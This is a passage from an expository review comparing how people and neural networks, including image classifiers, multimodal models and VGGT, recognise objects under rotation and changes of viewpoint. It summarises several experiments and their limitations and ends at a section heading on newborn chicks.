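Networks did much better with real objects that people had filmed while walking around them. On ten categories, including benches, toasters and bicycles, average accuracy was only 5.2 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large collections were almost as accurate on the films as on the photographs. But the films contained mostly views that are also common in photographs, since someone walking around a bench never sees it upside down.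 Large training sets seem to give good constancy across ordinary changes of viewpoint but much weaker constancy across unusual ones.

### Rotation and size together

Because objects outside the laboratory may be both tilted and far away, Abbas and Deny rotated objects about three axes at once and also shrank them, on a plain grey background. The networks' accuracy was between 24.5 and 78.2 percentage points lower than in usual poses, and even EfficientNet-L2 was right only about 75 per cent of the time.

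For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result well:

accuracy with both changes = accuracy with rotation × accuracy with rescaling.

A network that names 80 per cent of rotated objects and 70 per cent of rescaled ones should name 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) of objects that are both rotated and rescaled, if the two kinds of failure are unrelated and either is enough to cause a mistake. Accuracy could be as high as 70 per cent if rotation and rescaling tended to cause failures on the same pictures, or as low as 50 per cent if they caused failures on different ones.

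If the rule also held for other changes, a network with 80 per cent accuracy under each of five separate changes would have only 33 per cent accuracy under all five combined. Abbas and Deny tested the rule only for rotation and size, and they did not test people.

The researchers examined the networks' mistakes by eye. EfficientNet-L2 mistook a tank for a shield and a cannon for a harp, which a person would probably not do. It also mistook the hammerhead for another kind of shark when its distinctive head was out of sight, which anyone might do. Without human scores, the researchers could not tell how many errors came from the networks and how many from pictures that did not show enough to identify the object.

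### People and networks on the same pictures

The human scores come from *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), which used computer models of 51 familiar objects, including a guitar, a corkscrew and a fire engine. The objects were shown without a background that could help identify them. Each had a clear upright pose and looked different from different sides.

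The experimenters showed EfficientNet-L2 each object in 180 random orientations and used its answers to choose the test pictures. The final set contained 147 pictures: 51 of upright objects, 51 of rotated objects that EfficientNet-L2 had recognised and 45 of rotated objects that it had got wrong. The last group was smaller because EfficientNet-L2 recognised six of the objects in all 180 orientations.

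Each picture came with two names, one of them correct. If EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified the picture, the wrong name was the network's incorrect answer. Otherwise, it was usually the network's second choice. For example, the wrong name was "sleeping bag" for the upright backpack and "neck brace" for the rotated one.

Of the 24 participants, half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed immediately by half a second of flickering coloured squares as a mask. The two names then appeared, and participants had unlimited time to choose. Each person saw each object in only one pose. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

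The experimenters gave the same choices to five image classifiers and to seven models that handle both pictures and text. They took each classifier's answer to be whichever of the two named classes it scored higher. The classifiers included convolutional networks and transformers, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 3.6 billion pictures. The models in the lower half of this table were current in 2024 or earlier, and newer versions have since replaced all of them.

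| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
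| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. The best classifier, SWAG, scored 70.1 per cent on the rotated objects, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The classifiers scored between 91 and 100 per cent on the same kind of picture when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the pictures' artificial look does not explain the drop.

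Among the models that also handle text, only the two versions of Gemini came close to people. Smaller differences between these models may not be meaningful, because scores shifted when the experimenters reworded the question. On the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong, Gemini's accuracy fell from 95 to 91 per cent and GPT-4o's rose from 76 to 78. The experimenters also counted any answer other than the two names as wrong, which may help explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance.

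The untimed test gave people some advantages. They had already glimpsed each picture once, although Ollikka and colleagues expect that this made a negligible difference. They could also use the two names on offer, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick", to reconsider an odd shape. An image classifier computes its scores for all 1,000 classes from the picture alone, so the two names don't affect them.

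### Pictures chosen by another network's mistakes

Almost half the rotated pictures were chosen because EfficientNet-L2 had failed on them, although Ollikka and colleagues report that it fails on only 14.5 per cent of random poses. EfficientNet-L2 was therefore left out of the comparison, but the selection is still unfair to other networks, which may share its weaknesses. The wrong names on those pictures had also already fooled a network.

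As a check, the experimenters scored the two groups of rotated pictures separately. The five classifiers averaged 54.2 per cent on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong and 80.0 per cent on those it had got right. People with unlimited time scored nearly 100 per cent on the second group. This is strong evidence of a real gap between people and networks, because pictures that one network had recognised should be easier for other networks.

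The selection made the gap look wider. If the two groups appeared in the same proportions as among random poses, the classifiers would average about 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76 per cent, still more than 20 percentage points behind people. This is a rough estimate, because the failure rate comes from the earlier study, which used different objects.

### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

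With 40 milliseconds of viewing time, people were about as accurate on rotated objects as the classifiers. This seems to support some researchers' proposal that feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only once from input to output, are good models of the brain's first moments of seeing an object. However, people and networks could have similar accuracy while failing on different pictures.

Ollikka and colleagues therefore used a measure called error consistency, from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020). Let o be the share of pictures on which two viewers are either both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the viewers' accuracies are p and q, the share expected by chance is

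e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and error consistency is

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e).

Suppose two viewers each name 70 of 100 pictures correctly, and they are both right on 60 and both wrong on 20. They agree on 80 pictures, so the observed agreement, o, is 0.80. By chance they would both be right on 49 and both wrong on 9, so the expected agreement, e, is 0.58. Error consistency is then 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A score of 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same pictures, and a score of 0 would mean their failures overlapped only as much as chance predicts.

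The classifiers' mistakes were significantly more consistent with each other than with the mistakes of people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The classifiers also did 26 percentage points worse on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had got wrong than on the other rotated pictures, while people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Two features of the experiment make the difference in error consistency less certain than its statistical significance suggests. Each person saw only a third of the pictures, so the experimenters combined the answers of three people into one complete set. Differences between those three people would lower the set's consistency with any other set. The choice of pictures also gives the classifiers some consistency, because they all make more errors on one group of pictures than the other. Given their average accuracies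 on the two groups, this alone would produce a consistency score of about 0.08.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reports that error consistency is a noisy measure when there are few trials, as is common in experiments with people. It concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to resolve differences between models.

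Low agreement between people and networks also means little unless people agree with one another. Ollikka and colleagues found that people's mistakes were less predictable than the networks'. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used the consistency between people as a ceiling and found that no model came close to it. That study used pictures with distortions such as blur and reduced contrast, and did not test unusual poses.

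Ollikka and colleagues infer from individual mistakes that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. The classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognised it even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. Many people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline and colour, while the classifiers identified it correctly, perhaps from the pattern on its body. The researchers acknowledge that separating the roles of structure and detail would require changing an object's surface texture independently of its shape.

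### Why people need more time

People recognised upright objects as accurately after 150 milliseconds as with no time limit. For rotated objects, accuracy rose by nearly 19 percentage points between 40 and 150 milliseconds and by about another 10 when the limit was removed. Recognising a rotated object seems to require an additional process that takes time, which agrees with the delays Jolicoeur found in naming rotated drawings.

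At short exposures, the objects people found hardest often pointed towards the viewer, like a corkscrew seen end-on, or had a distinctive part out of view, such as the face of a watch. A few pictures were difficult even though the object was rotated only in the picture plane.

People may simply need to gather more evidence to recognize an object in an unusual pose. Coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look provides more complete and reliable information. People might need less of it to recognize an upright object because that view is familiar.

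Feedback within the visual system is another possibility. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals travel mainly from earlier visual areas to later ones. After that, later areas also influence earlier ones, and previous research suggests that a mask disrupts this feedback. A mask after 40 milliseconds would prevent most of it, while a mask after 150 milliseconds would leave time for some. Other experiments have linked such feedback to recognizing partly hidden objects.

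The visual areas also exchange signals with memory areas and with frontal areas that help direct the eyes. With more time, a person can look at several parts of an object in turn and combine what they see. Ollikka and colleagues point out that these slower exchanges probably begin after about 150 milliseconds, so they could explain the final improvement but not the larger one before it.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the timed tests the names appeared only after the mask, while in the untimed test they were visible from the start, so part of the final improvement may come from knowing what to look for. The time limits also applied only to seeing the picture, so people could keep thinking about what they remembered afterwards, and perhaps rotate it mentally. At the speed Shepard and Metzler measured, a 90-degree mental rotation would take about a second and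 a half.

An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation for every picture, however difficult. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that feedback might make networks more robust to unusual poses. But feedback alone is unlikely to be enough, because CORnet-S, which has some feedback, failed on the same depth rotations as the feed-forward networks that Cooper and colleagues tested.

Viewing time also helps explain why earlier studies found networks equal to people or better. Kheradpisheh and colleagues compared their networks with people who saw each picture for only 25 milliseconds. On plain backgrounds, those people named more than 90 per cent of objects correctly, far more than Ollikka and colleagues' subjects did in 40 milliseconds. But they had to distinguish only four categories that look very different, and the objects were rotated by no more than 90 degrees in either direction.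 They also saw a short blank between the picture and the mask.

### Upside-down objects made of dots

With only two names to choose from and no time limit, people scored so close to 100 per cent that the test could have missed a small effect of rotation. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025), in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, used a harder test. They showed each object only as a point cloud, a set of dots scattered over its surface, and asked people to choose among ten names, including chair, piano and lamp. Each object turned about a vertical axis for three seconds, so its motion revealed its three-dimensional shape. One group of 55 people saw the objects upright, and another of 47 saw them upside down.

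The experimenters compared them with two networks that take the three-dimensional coordinates of the dots as input: DGCNN, which uses a form of convolution that compares each dot with its neighbours, and Point Transformer, a transformer. Like the networks that Vadgama and colleagues tested, these two networks did not have to work out depth from a flat picture.

With upright objects, people were right 86 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on how many of the 1,024 dots remained. Point Transformer did about as well. DGCNN came close to human accuracy with many dots but fell to 48.6 per cent when only a fifth were left.

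Turning the objects upside down lowered people's accuracy, even when they had three seconds to look, but people still did better than both networks. Point Transformer lost less accuracy than DGCNN. The networks were trained on pictures that varied in size, position and number of dots but not in orientation, so their difficulty with upside-down objects fits the idea that invariance comes from training on the transformation. People had presumably seen upturned cups and chairs before, so their advantage could also come from experience.

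Fu and colleagues traced Point Transformer's success with sparse dots to a step that repeatedly reduces the number of points, which makes the network combine local details into a description of the whole object. When only a fifth of the dots were shown, adding this step to DGCNN raised its accuracy from 48.6 to 82.9 per cent. They reported this improvement for upright objects, so it does not show that the step also helps with upside-down ones.

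### Newer models and undisclosed training data

Nobody appears to have published results for late-2026 models on Ollikka and colleagues' pictures. The closest test is in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, which showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The rotations were 90, 180 and 270 degrees in the picture plane. On photographs of familiar things such as dogs and guitars, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Their scores were 92.3 and 86.5 per cent on sketches of the same kinds of thing, and lower still on handwritten characters, many from unfamiliar scripts.

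Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted two different photographs as a match but rejected about 15 per cent of true matches. The smaller open-weight models were much more biased towards rejection, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted only 29 per cent of true matches. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, since models did better when asked whether two pictures showed the same object than whether one was a rotated version of the other. GPT-5.2's result suggests that in-plane rotation of familiar objects in photographs is now close to solved for the best models. It does not show how well they handle rotation in depth, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

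*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that twelve models averaged 87.8 per cent accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated, and strong models were nearly perfect, though they judged the angle poorly. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that models could recognise a rotated picture but could not predict from the original how it would look after a half turn. Recognising an unusual pose is therefore a separate ability from working out how rotation changes a picture.

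Vision in general remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on tasks that most people find easy. The five best were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all the models' wrong answers. The test covers counting, colours and spatial relations, among other things, but has no category for object pose.

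How well a model tolerates changes of viewpoint can also depend on the task. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether image encoders, which turn pictures into features for other systems to use, could mark an object's parts in new views. DINOv3 did best overall, and the study suggests that its training helped by rewarding similar features for altered copies of the same picture. SigLIP2, which learns to match pictures with text, did much worse, even though its predecessor SigLIP had beaten all five image classifiers at naming rotated objects. Features that identify an object from an unusual side may not show where its parts are.

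These scores do not show how the best commercial models acquired their tolerance of rotation, because the companies do not disclose the training pictures. Gemini 1.5 may have trained on more pictures than the image classifiers, or on more pictures of rotated objects. It may have already seen some of the test objects, which Ollikka and colleagues took from a public website. Or it may have used the two names to reinterpret a confusing picture, as people can. Ollikka and colleagues could not determine which of these explanations was right.

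Gemini's success also can't be used as evidence for or against the claim that standard networks need training on a transformation to become invariant to it, because we don't know what its training pictures showed. If they included plenty of upside-down fire engines, the result fits the claim. If they included upside-down cars and chairs but no fire engines, Gemini transferred its tolerance from those classes to fire engines. If they included hardly any upside-down objects at all, the result would be strong evidence against the claim.

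SWAG trained on 3.6 billion pictures, but we cannot tell from that total how many showed a bus from below. Testing a model on newly made objects would ensure that it had not seen those objects before, but it could still have seen similar ones in the same poses. To find out what large-scale training contributes, a developer would have to count the poses in the training pictures, or train a second copy of the model without the unusual poses of some classes.

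## Matching unfamiliar shapes across views: people and networks compared

Names help people and models recognise everyday objects in odd poses, but a viewer can identify a newly made lump of clay only by its shape. Matching such shapes across viewpoints therefore tests online invariance to depth rotation, which networks trained to name objects mostly lack.

### The odd-one-out task

In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and image models match objects across viewpoints. Each test uses three pictures. Two show the same object from different viewpoints, the third shows a different object, and the viewer picks out the different one. In a variant, people saw one picture and chose which of two others showed the same object. The benchmark, called MOCHI, has over 2,000 sets of pictures and about 35,000 answers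 from more than 500 people.

The pictures come from four collections. One has colour photographs of familiar objects and of invented figures called greebles, and another has grey animals, chairs, aeroplanes and faces pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. A third has everyday objects without surface texture, and both objects in a set always belong to the same class. The last has computer-generated abstract shapes. The task is often harder than Biscione and Bowers's five-choice test, which mostly mixed objects from different classes.

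To combine the two versions of the task, the experimenters rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100 per cent. If p is the share of correct answers and g the share expected from guessing, the normalised accuracy is

(p − g)/(1 − g).

People's normalised accuracy averaged about 78 per cent and ranged from 40 to 100 per cent between conditions. A score of 78 per cent is equivalent to finding the odd picture 85 per cent of the time when guessing would give 33 per cent.

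The best network, DINOv2-Giant, scored 44 per cent. DINOv2-Base, with about a thirteenth as many weights, scored about 33 per cent. Three versions of CLIP scored between 23 and 33 per cent, and networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures did no better than chance. Each network processed the three pictures separately, and a simple classifier then used the differences between the pictures' features to predict which ones showed the same object. The experimenters had trained this classifier on other sets of the same kind, so the networks had some help that people did not.

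DINOv2-Giant came close to people when the objects looked very different, but fell to chance on photographs of similar familiar objects, which people still matched fairly well. People also took longer on the sets the model got wrong. They tended to look at the same places as each other, but these were not the places DINOv2 weighted most heavily. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people do only about as well as networks when they see the pictures very briefly or have damage to brain areas that combine successive glimpses.

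Features from single-image networks also change too much between views to match individual points on an object. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) compared features directly to match patches showing the same point in two pictures. Every network did worse as the viewpoint changed more, and some that were among the best at small changes were among the worst at large ones. DINOv2 did best overall, but its accuracy was very low for widely separated views.

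### A network trained on several views of each scene

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, gave the MOCHI task to VGGT, a network that learns from several pictures of one scene at a time. In training, VGGT receives views of a room, for example, from different positions and predicts where each camera stood and the depth of each pixel (its distance from the camera). Doing this well requires matching the parts of the pictures that show the same point in the room. The training objective doesn't refer to objects or their names.

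VGGT passes each picture through DINOv2-Large, whose weights stay fixed, and then through 24 transformer layers that can relate patches in different pictures. No layer contains a formula for three-dimensional geometry, but the training supplies correct depths and camera positions. The researchers compare these to the information people get from having two eyes, touching things and sensing their own movement, but acknowledge that the match is imperfect. For example, VGGT's camera positions are expressed in one coordinate system for the whole scene rather than as the viewer's own movements.

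The comparison used about 25,000 answers from more than 300 people. The last column of this table shows each score as the equivalent share of correct answers with three pictures.

| Viewer | Normalised accuracy | Correct answers with three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89% |
| People | 78.9% | 86% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% | 52% |

VGGT and people did not differ to a statistically significant degree across the 21 conditions, which included familiar objects and abstract shapes. VGGT may have seen many chairs and tables from several sides in its training scenes, so its success with the abstract shapes is better evidence of online invariance. It also succeeded at large depth rotations, where Cooper and colleagues' networks mostly failed. Those networks learned only to name objects, whereas VGGT had to relate the views to one another.

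### How VGGT gives an answer without training on the task

VGGT cannot report which picture is the odd one out, because its outputs describe depth and camera position. Bonnen and colleagues instead used a confidence value that it produces for every pixel along with its estimate of depth. Leaving out a term that compares neighbouring pixels, the training cost for one pixel is

c × |error| − α log c,

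where c is the confidence, the error is the difference between the predicted and true depth, and α is a constant. High confidence multiplies the cost of an error, while the second part of the formula penalises low confidence. The cost is lowest when c = α/|error|. VGGT doesn't know the error when it makes a prediction, so the best it can do is to give high confidence where it expects a small error. Where it expects an error twice as large, it should give half the confidence.

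Two views of the same object usually have many points in common, which helps with estimating depth, so VGGT's confidence should be higher for them than for pictures of two different objects. The experimenters gave VGGT the three possible pairs of pictures, averaged the confidence over each pair, and chose the picture whose two pairs had the lowest average confidence. This is always equivalent to treating the pair with the highest confidence as the match. For example, if the two views of one object give a confidence of 8, and pairing each of them with the other object gives 5 and 4, then the other object's pairs average 4.5, compared with 6.5 and 6 for the two views, and this method correctly picks the other object.

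The task therefore requires only that VGGT be more confident about the true match than about the other two pairs. It could do this and still be too confident about pictures that have nothing in common. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) found that VGGT and three similar networks can produce detailed three-dimensional structure from pictures of unrelated scenes, copies of one picture and even random noise. If VGGT had to judge whether just two pictures showed the same object, as Shepard and Metzler's subjects did, an experimenter would need to set a fixed confidence threshold, and VGGT might do much worse.

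### What could explain the improvement

VGGT differs from its image encoder, DINOv2-Large, in several ways. It was trained on multiple views of each scene with a different objective, has 24 more layers, and processes two test pictures together. The experimenters also obtained answers differently, using confidence for VGGT and the similarity between features for DINOv2-Large.

How the answer is extracted from each model explains little of the gap. Bonnen and colleagues found that VGGT's features for pictures of the same object became more alike from layer to layer, while those for different objects became less alike, so the answer can be read from its features as well as from its confidence. In the 2024 experiment, DINOv2-Large still reached only 40 per cent when given a classifier trained on similar sets.

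The researchers also tested three other networks trained on several views of each scene: DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3. These networks also process the test pictures together, but none reached human accuracy, so these two features are not enough by themselves. The four networks differ in design, size and training data, so the comparison does not show what else VGGT needed. The researchers chose VGGT for the detailed analysis because it did best on this benchmark, which may slightly inflate its score.

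No control experiment separates the effect of VGGT's training from the effect of processing the pictures together. One could train its 24 layers on the same scenes but give them only one picture at a time. If the resulting features matched objects well, the improvement would come mainly from learning about three-dimensional shape. If they did not, VGGT's success would depend on comparing the pictures point by point, which it cannot do with an object held only in memory. People in this task could also look back and forth between the pictures, whereas in Rock and colleagues' wire-shape experiments they had to remember the first view.

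VGGT's success fits the claim that standard networks become invariant to a transformation only when they train on it, since its training included many changes in viewpoint. But it did not need to see the test objects, or probably anything much like the abstract ones, from several sides. Bonnen and colleagues see VGGT's success as support for the view that people learn to perceive shape through general learning mechanisms. It shows that such learning can produce human-level accuracy without built-in geometry, but VGGT, unlike children, received exact depths for its training pictures.

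### Difficulty and response time

Trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. The researchers measured how much VGGT's confidence in the pair it chose exceeded its confidence in the other two, then sorted the trials by this margin into 30 groups. People were right 63.0 per cent of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5 per cent in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

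They also looked for the earliest layer at which VGGT's features gave the correct answer and continued to give it in every later layer. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each extra layer that VGGT needed, with average times ranging from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. The correlation was 0.80, again across groups of trials. Averaging within groups makes correlations look stronger because it removes most of the variation between individual trials. After controlling for VGGT's confidence, the correlation was 0.16, so the number of layers accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the remaining variation in response time.

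Hard comparisons may need more processing in any system. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge this possible explanation and point out that VGGT makes a single pass through its layers, while people move their eyes between parts of the objects. The result also doesn't explain why response time grows steadily with angle in mental rotation.

### A virtual-reality test of mental rotation

Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, built a network that rotates shapes internally. They first observed how people do this by letting them turn one of the objects. Nineteen volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and judged whether two ten-cube shapes matched or were mirror images, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. The shapes differed by a rotation of 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees about the vertical axis. The researchers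 excluded four people who responded unusually slowly even when the shapes were aligned.

In half the sessions, people could only look at the shapes. In the other half, they could also turn the right-hand shape with a thumbstick. The shape disappeared while it turned, so they could not watch it until it matched, and saw only a ring with a moving ball that showed the angle. Accuracy was 91 per cent without the thumbstick and 95 per cent with it.

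On average, people turned the shape only about once per trial, by 73 degrees. They usually stopped within 45 degrees of the other shape and answered about a second later, however large the original angle between the shapes. Some answers at large angles were also very fast. Khazoum and colleagues conclude that people can mentally rotate a shape in jumps, not only at the steady 60 degrees a second that Shepard and Metzler proposed.

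They suggest that rough alignment was enough because people describe a shape by the directions of its parts. Starting from the nearest cube, one could list the nine steps to the other cubes as up, down, left, right, forwards or backwards. A small turn doesn't change the list, but a quarter turn changes "backwards" to "right", for example, while leaving "up" and "down" the same. The circle therefore divides into four quadrants, each with its own description of the shape.

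### The three modules of the model

The model combines this kind of description with a rotatable internal representation:

1. An encoder, trained on pairs of views, turns each picture into a three-dimensional grid of numbers that a program can rotate.
2. A transformer converts the grid into the list of nine directions. It learned from about 200,000 pictures with correct lists.
3. A small network compares the lists for the two shapes. It answers "same" or "mirror image", or calls for a turn of one quadrant in either direction or of two quadrants.

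If the third module calls for a turn, the program rotates the grid for one of the shapes and runs the second and third modules again. The trial counts as a failure if the model has not answered after six turns. The model was right 96 per cent of the time on 58 shapes that none of the modules had trained on.

On average, the model made no turns when the shapes were aligned, 0.71 when they differed by 60 degrees, and 1.03 when they differed by 120 or 180. This is because each quadrant covers 90 degrees, so a difference of 60 degrees puts the shapes in different quadrants about two thirds of the time, and a difference of 120 or 180 degrees always does.

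If every turn takes the same time, the model predicts that responses slow down as the angle grows to 120 degrees, as people's do. The predicted increase isn't quite linear, since the first 60 degrees add 0.71 turns and the next 60 only 0.32. The model predicts no further slowing between 120 and 180 degrees. People did slow down over that range when they had to rotate the shape mentally, but not when they used the thumbstick. Khazoum and colleagues suggest that larger mental rotations may take the brain longer, but their model has no mechanism for this.

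The model also fails to match people on individual trials. At a given angle, people who made more turns did not take significantly longer, and the model's mistakes did not coincide with people's. The evidence therefore supports the model more as an account of average behaviour than of individual trials.

### What happens when parts of the model are removed

The researchers tested simpler versions to find out which parts the model needs.

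| Version | Accuracy on new shapes |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96% |
| Ordinary networks trained directly to compare two pictures | About 50% (chance) |
| No rotatable grid | Could not describe the shapes reliably |
| Second module replaced by a single layer with random weights | 38% |
| Second module without the part that writes the list | 91% |
| No rotation, only a comparison of the two lists | 97% |

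The ordinary networks, which included a ResNet and a vision transformer, were almost perfect on the shapes they had trained on but failed on new ones, except when rotation was limited to the picture plane. These results closely resemble those of Cooper and colleagues.

The version that could not rotate the grid was as accurate as the full model. Its last module had enough layers to learn how the lists for different quadrants correspond. When that module had only one layer, accuracy was 96 per cent with rotation and 86 per cent without, so rotating the grid can simplify the comparison. The rotatable grid and the description matter more for accuracy than rotation itself, but the model reproduces people's behaviour only when it rotates the grid.

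The model is much narrower than human vision. The researchers trained it on 200 shapes of the same kind as the test shapes, and it cannot handle other kinds. The tests turned the shapes only about the vertical axis, at a fixed height. Because the researchers built in the formula for rotation and supplied the correct descriptions, the model shows how a visual system could carry out mental rotation but not how it would acquire the necessary components. VGGT handles far more kinds of object without such built-in components, though it does not rotate anything.

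### Knowing how an object has turned

Khazoum and colleagues suggest that people may rotate shapes mentally because doing so lets them find the angle between the shapes as well as whether they match. A fully invariant representation would not contain that angle.

*Rotated, but How Far?* tested how well models that answer questions about pictures can judge rotation, using photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. The table gives accuracy on five of the paper's eight tasks.

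| Task | Nine open-weight models, average | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the object has turned | 84.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Compare the turn with 90 degrees | 37.1% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Call the turn small, medium or large | 39.2% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Choose the exact angle from nine | 19.6% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Find the view after a described turn | 28.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Guessing would give 33.3 per cent on the second and third tasks and 11.1 per cent on the fourth. The high scores for detecting a turn may overstate the models' ability to recognise rotation. The turntable set has only one photograph for each angle, so a pair with no turn was apparently the same photograph twice. A model could succeed by detecting any difference between the two images, as Biscione and Bowers's control network probably did.

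People's mistakes about the exact angle were usually small, such as confusing 30 degrees with 45. Three open-weight models that the researchers examined more closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 92 per cent of their answers. They did so even without the pictures, which suggests that the bias comes from language. The pictures did little except help the models recognise when there had been no turn.

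In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in 24 models tested on more than 33,000 multiple-choice questions. The best scores were 54.2 per cent on broad questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, and 45.0 per cent on questions about angles. Questions about rotations around more than one axis were among the hardest. GPT-5.4 is no longer one of the newest models, and newer ones may do better on both benchmarks.

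These failures are compatible with the success of models such as GPT-5.2 at matching rotated photographs, because that test showed both pictures and the rotation was in the picture plane. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* found that models have more trouble predicting how a short string of characters will read after rotation, such as "61" becoming "19" when turned upside down. The best model read 96 per cent of the rotated strings correctly when it could see them, but predicted only 6 per cent of them from the upright picture. Models also failed when they received the string as text instead of a picture, so poor vision is not the only cause.

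### Information that models have but do not use

A model can misjudge an angle that its image encoder has preserved. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) rotated pictures in steps of 1 degree and gave them to four models that judged the rotation badly. They then trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the encoder's features, to predict the angle. Its average error was less than 3 degrees, which contradicts the suggestion that such encoders discard orientation.

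Gopinath and colleagues trained a separate readout for each picture, or for each combination of object and background, on 80 per cent of the angles and tested it on the rest, so almost every test angle was next to a training angle. The result shows that the features change smoothly as a particular picture turns, but not that the encoders represent angle in the same way for every object. Estimating the angle of a picture already seen at nearby angles is much easier than judging the angle of an unfamiliar object.

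*Rotated, but How Far?* provides stronger evidence because its readouts worked for depth rotation and on objects they had not been trained on. They classified turns as small, medium or large more accurately than the models' own answers did. The researchers then trained a small decoder on other collections of objects and added its estimate to the question as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the same task from 40.7 to 66.7 per cent without changing the model. Some of the failure therefore occurs between the visual features and the answer. But exact angles were hard to recover even from the features, so using the existing information better would not bring the models up to human accuracy.

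### Viewing directions outside the range of training cameras

A readout may succeed by using simple clues, such as the size of an object in the picture or the position of its shadow. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested for this by placing the camera where none of the readout's training cameras had been. Each computer-generated scene contained a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved around them, its aim and zoom changed to keep the centres of both spheres at the same two pixels, so the spheres' positions in the picture gave no clue to the viewing direction.

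Ding took features from eight networks already trained on pictures, including DINOv2, CLIP and several image generators, without changing their weights. A linear readout predicted cos α and sin α, where α is the horizontal viewing direction relative to the pair of spheres. Using these two numbers avoids treating 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart. Ding trained the readouts on six circular camera paths and tested them with new scenes and four elliptical paths, parts of which lay well outside the range of the training cameras.

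A small network received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. Within the range of the training cameras, its average error was 2.4 degrees, about as good as the best readouts. Outside that range, its error rose to 63 degrees, where guessing would give 90. The readouts from seven of the eight networks were off by only 6 to 8 degrees there, and the readout from Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, was off by 22. The networks' features therefore contained more information about viewing direction than these measurements did.

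Only the readouts can be said to have extrapolated, because the networks themselves may have seen similar viewpoints in their original training pictures. The extrapolation also depended on the objects. Readouts from DINOv2 and PixArt-α, one of the image generators, failed outside the range when cylinders, or cubes lined up with the pair, replaced the spheres. The visible parts of these shapes change with the camera's height as well as its direction, and the cameras outside the range were also at unfamiliar heights for those directions.

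With scanned household objects, Ding found that a different pattern of features represented direction for each pair, and a readout trained on one pair did not extrapolate beyond the cameras it had trained on. Invariance to depth rotation is similarly hard to transfer, since the relation between a network's features and the view may differ from one object to the next.

Ding also changed the direction represented inside PixArt-α to see whether the generated picture would turn. Removing the pattern for direction raised the readout's error in the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, so later layers received much of their information about direction through that pattern. But when Ding set the pattern to a direction 90 or 180 degrees away, the generated view turned by no more than 7 degrees. The changes mostly affected the spheres' material, their shadows and the texture of the floor.

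## Evidence from newborn animals, infants and altered experience

Adults have spent decades watching objects turn, approach and recede, so their skill at matching new shapes could come from experience or be present from birth. A newly hatched chick has no such experience. It can walk and feed itself on its first day and needs no parent, so experimenters can hatch it in darkness and control everything it sees.

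### Raising chicks with a single object

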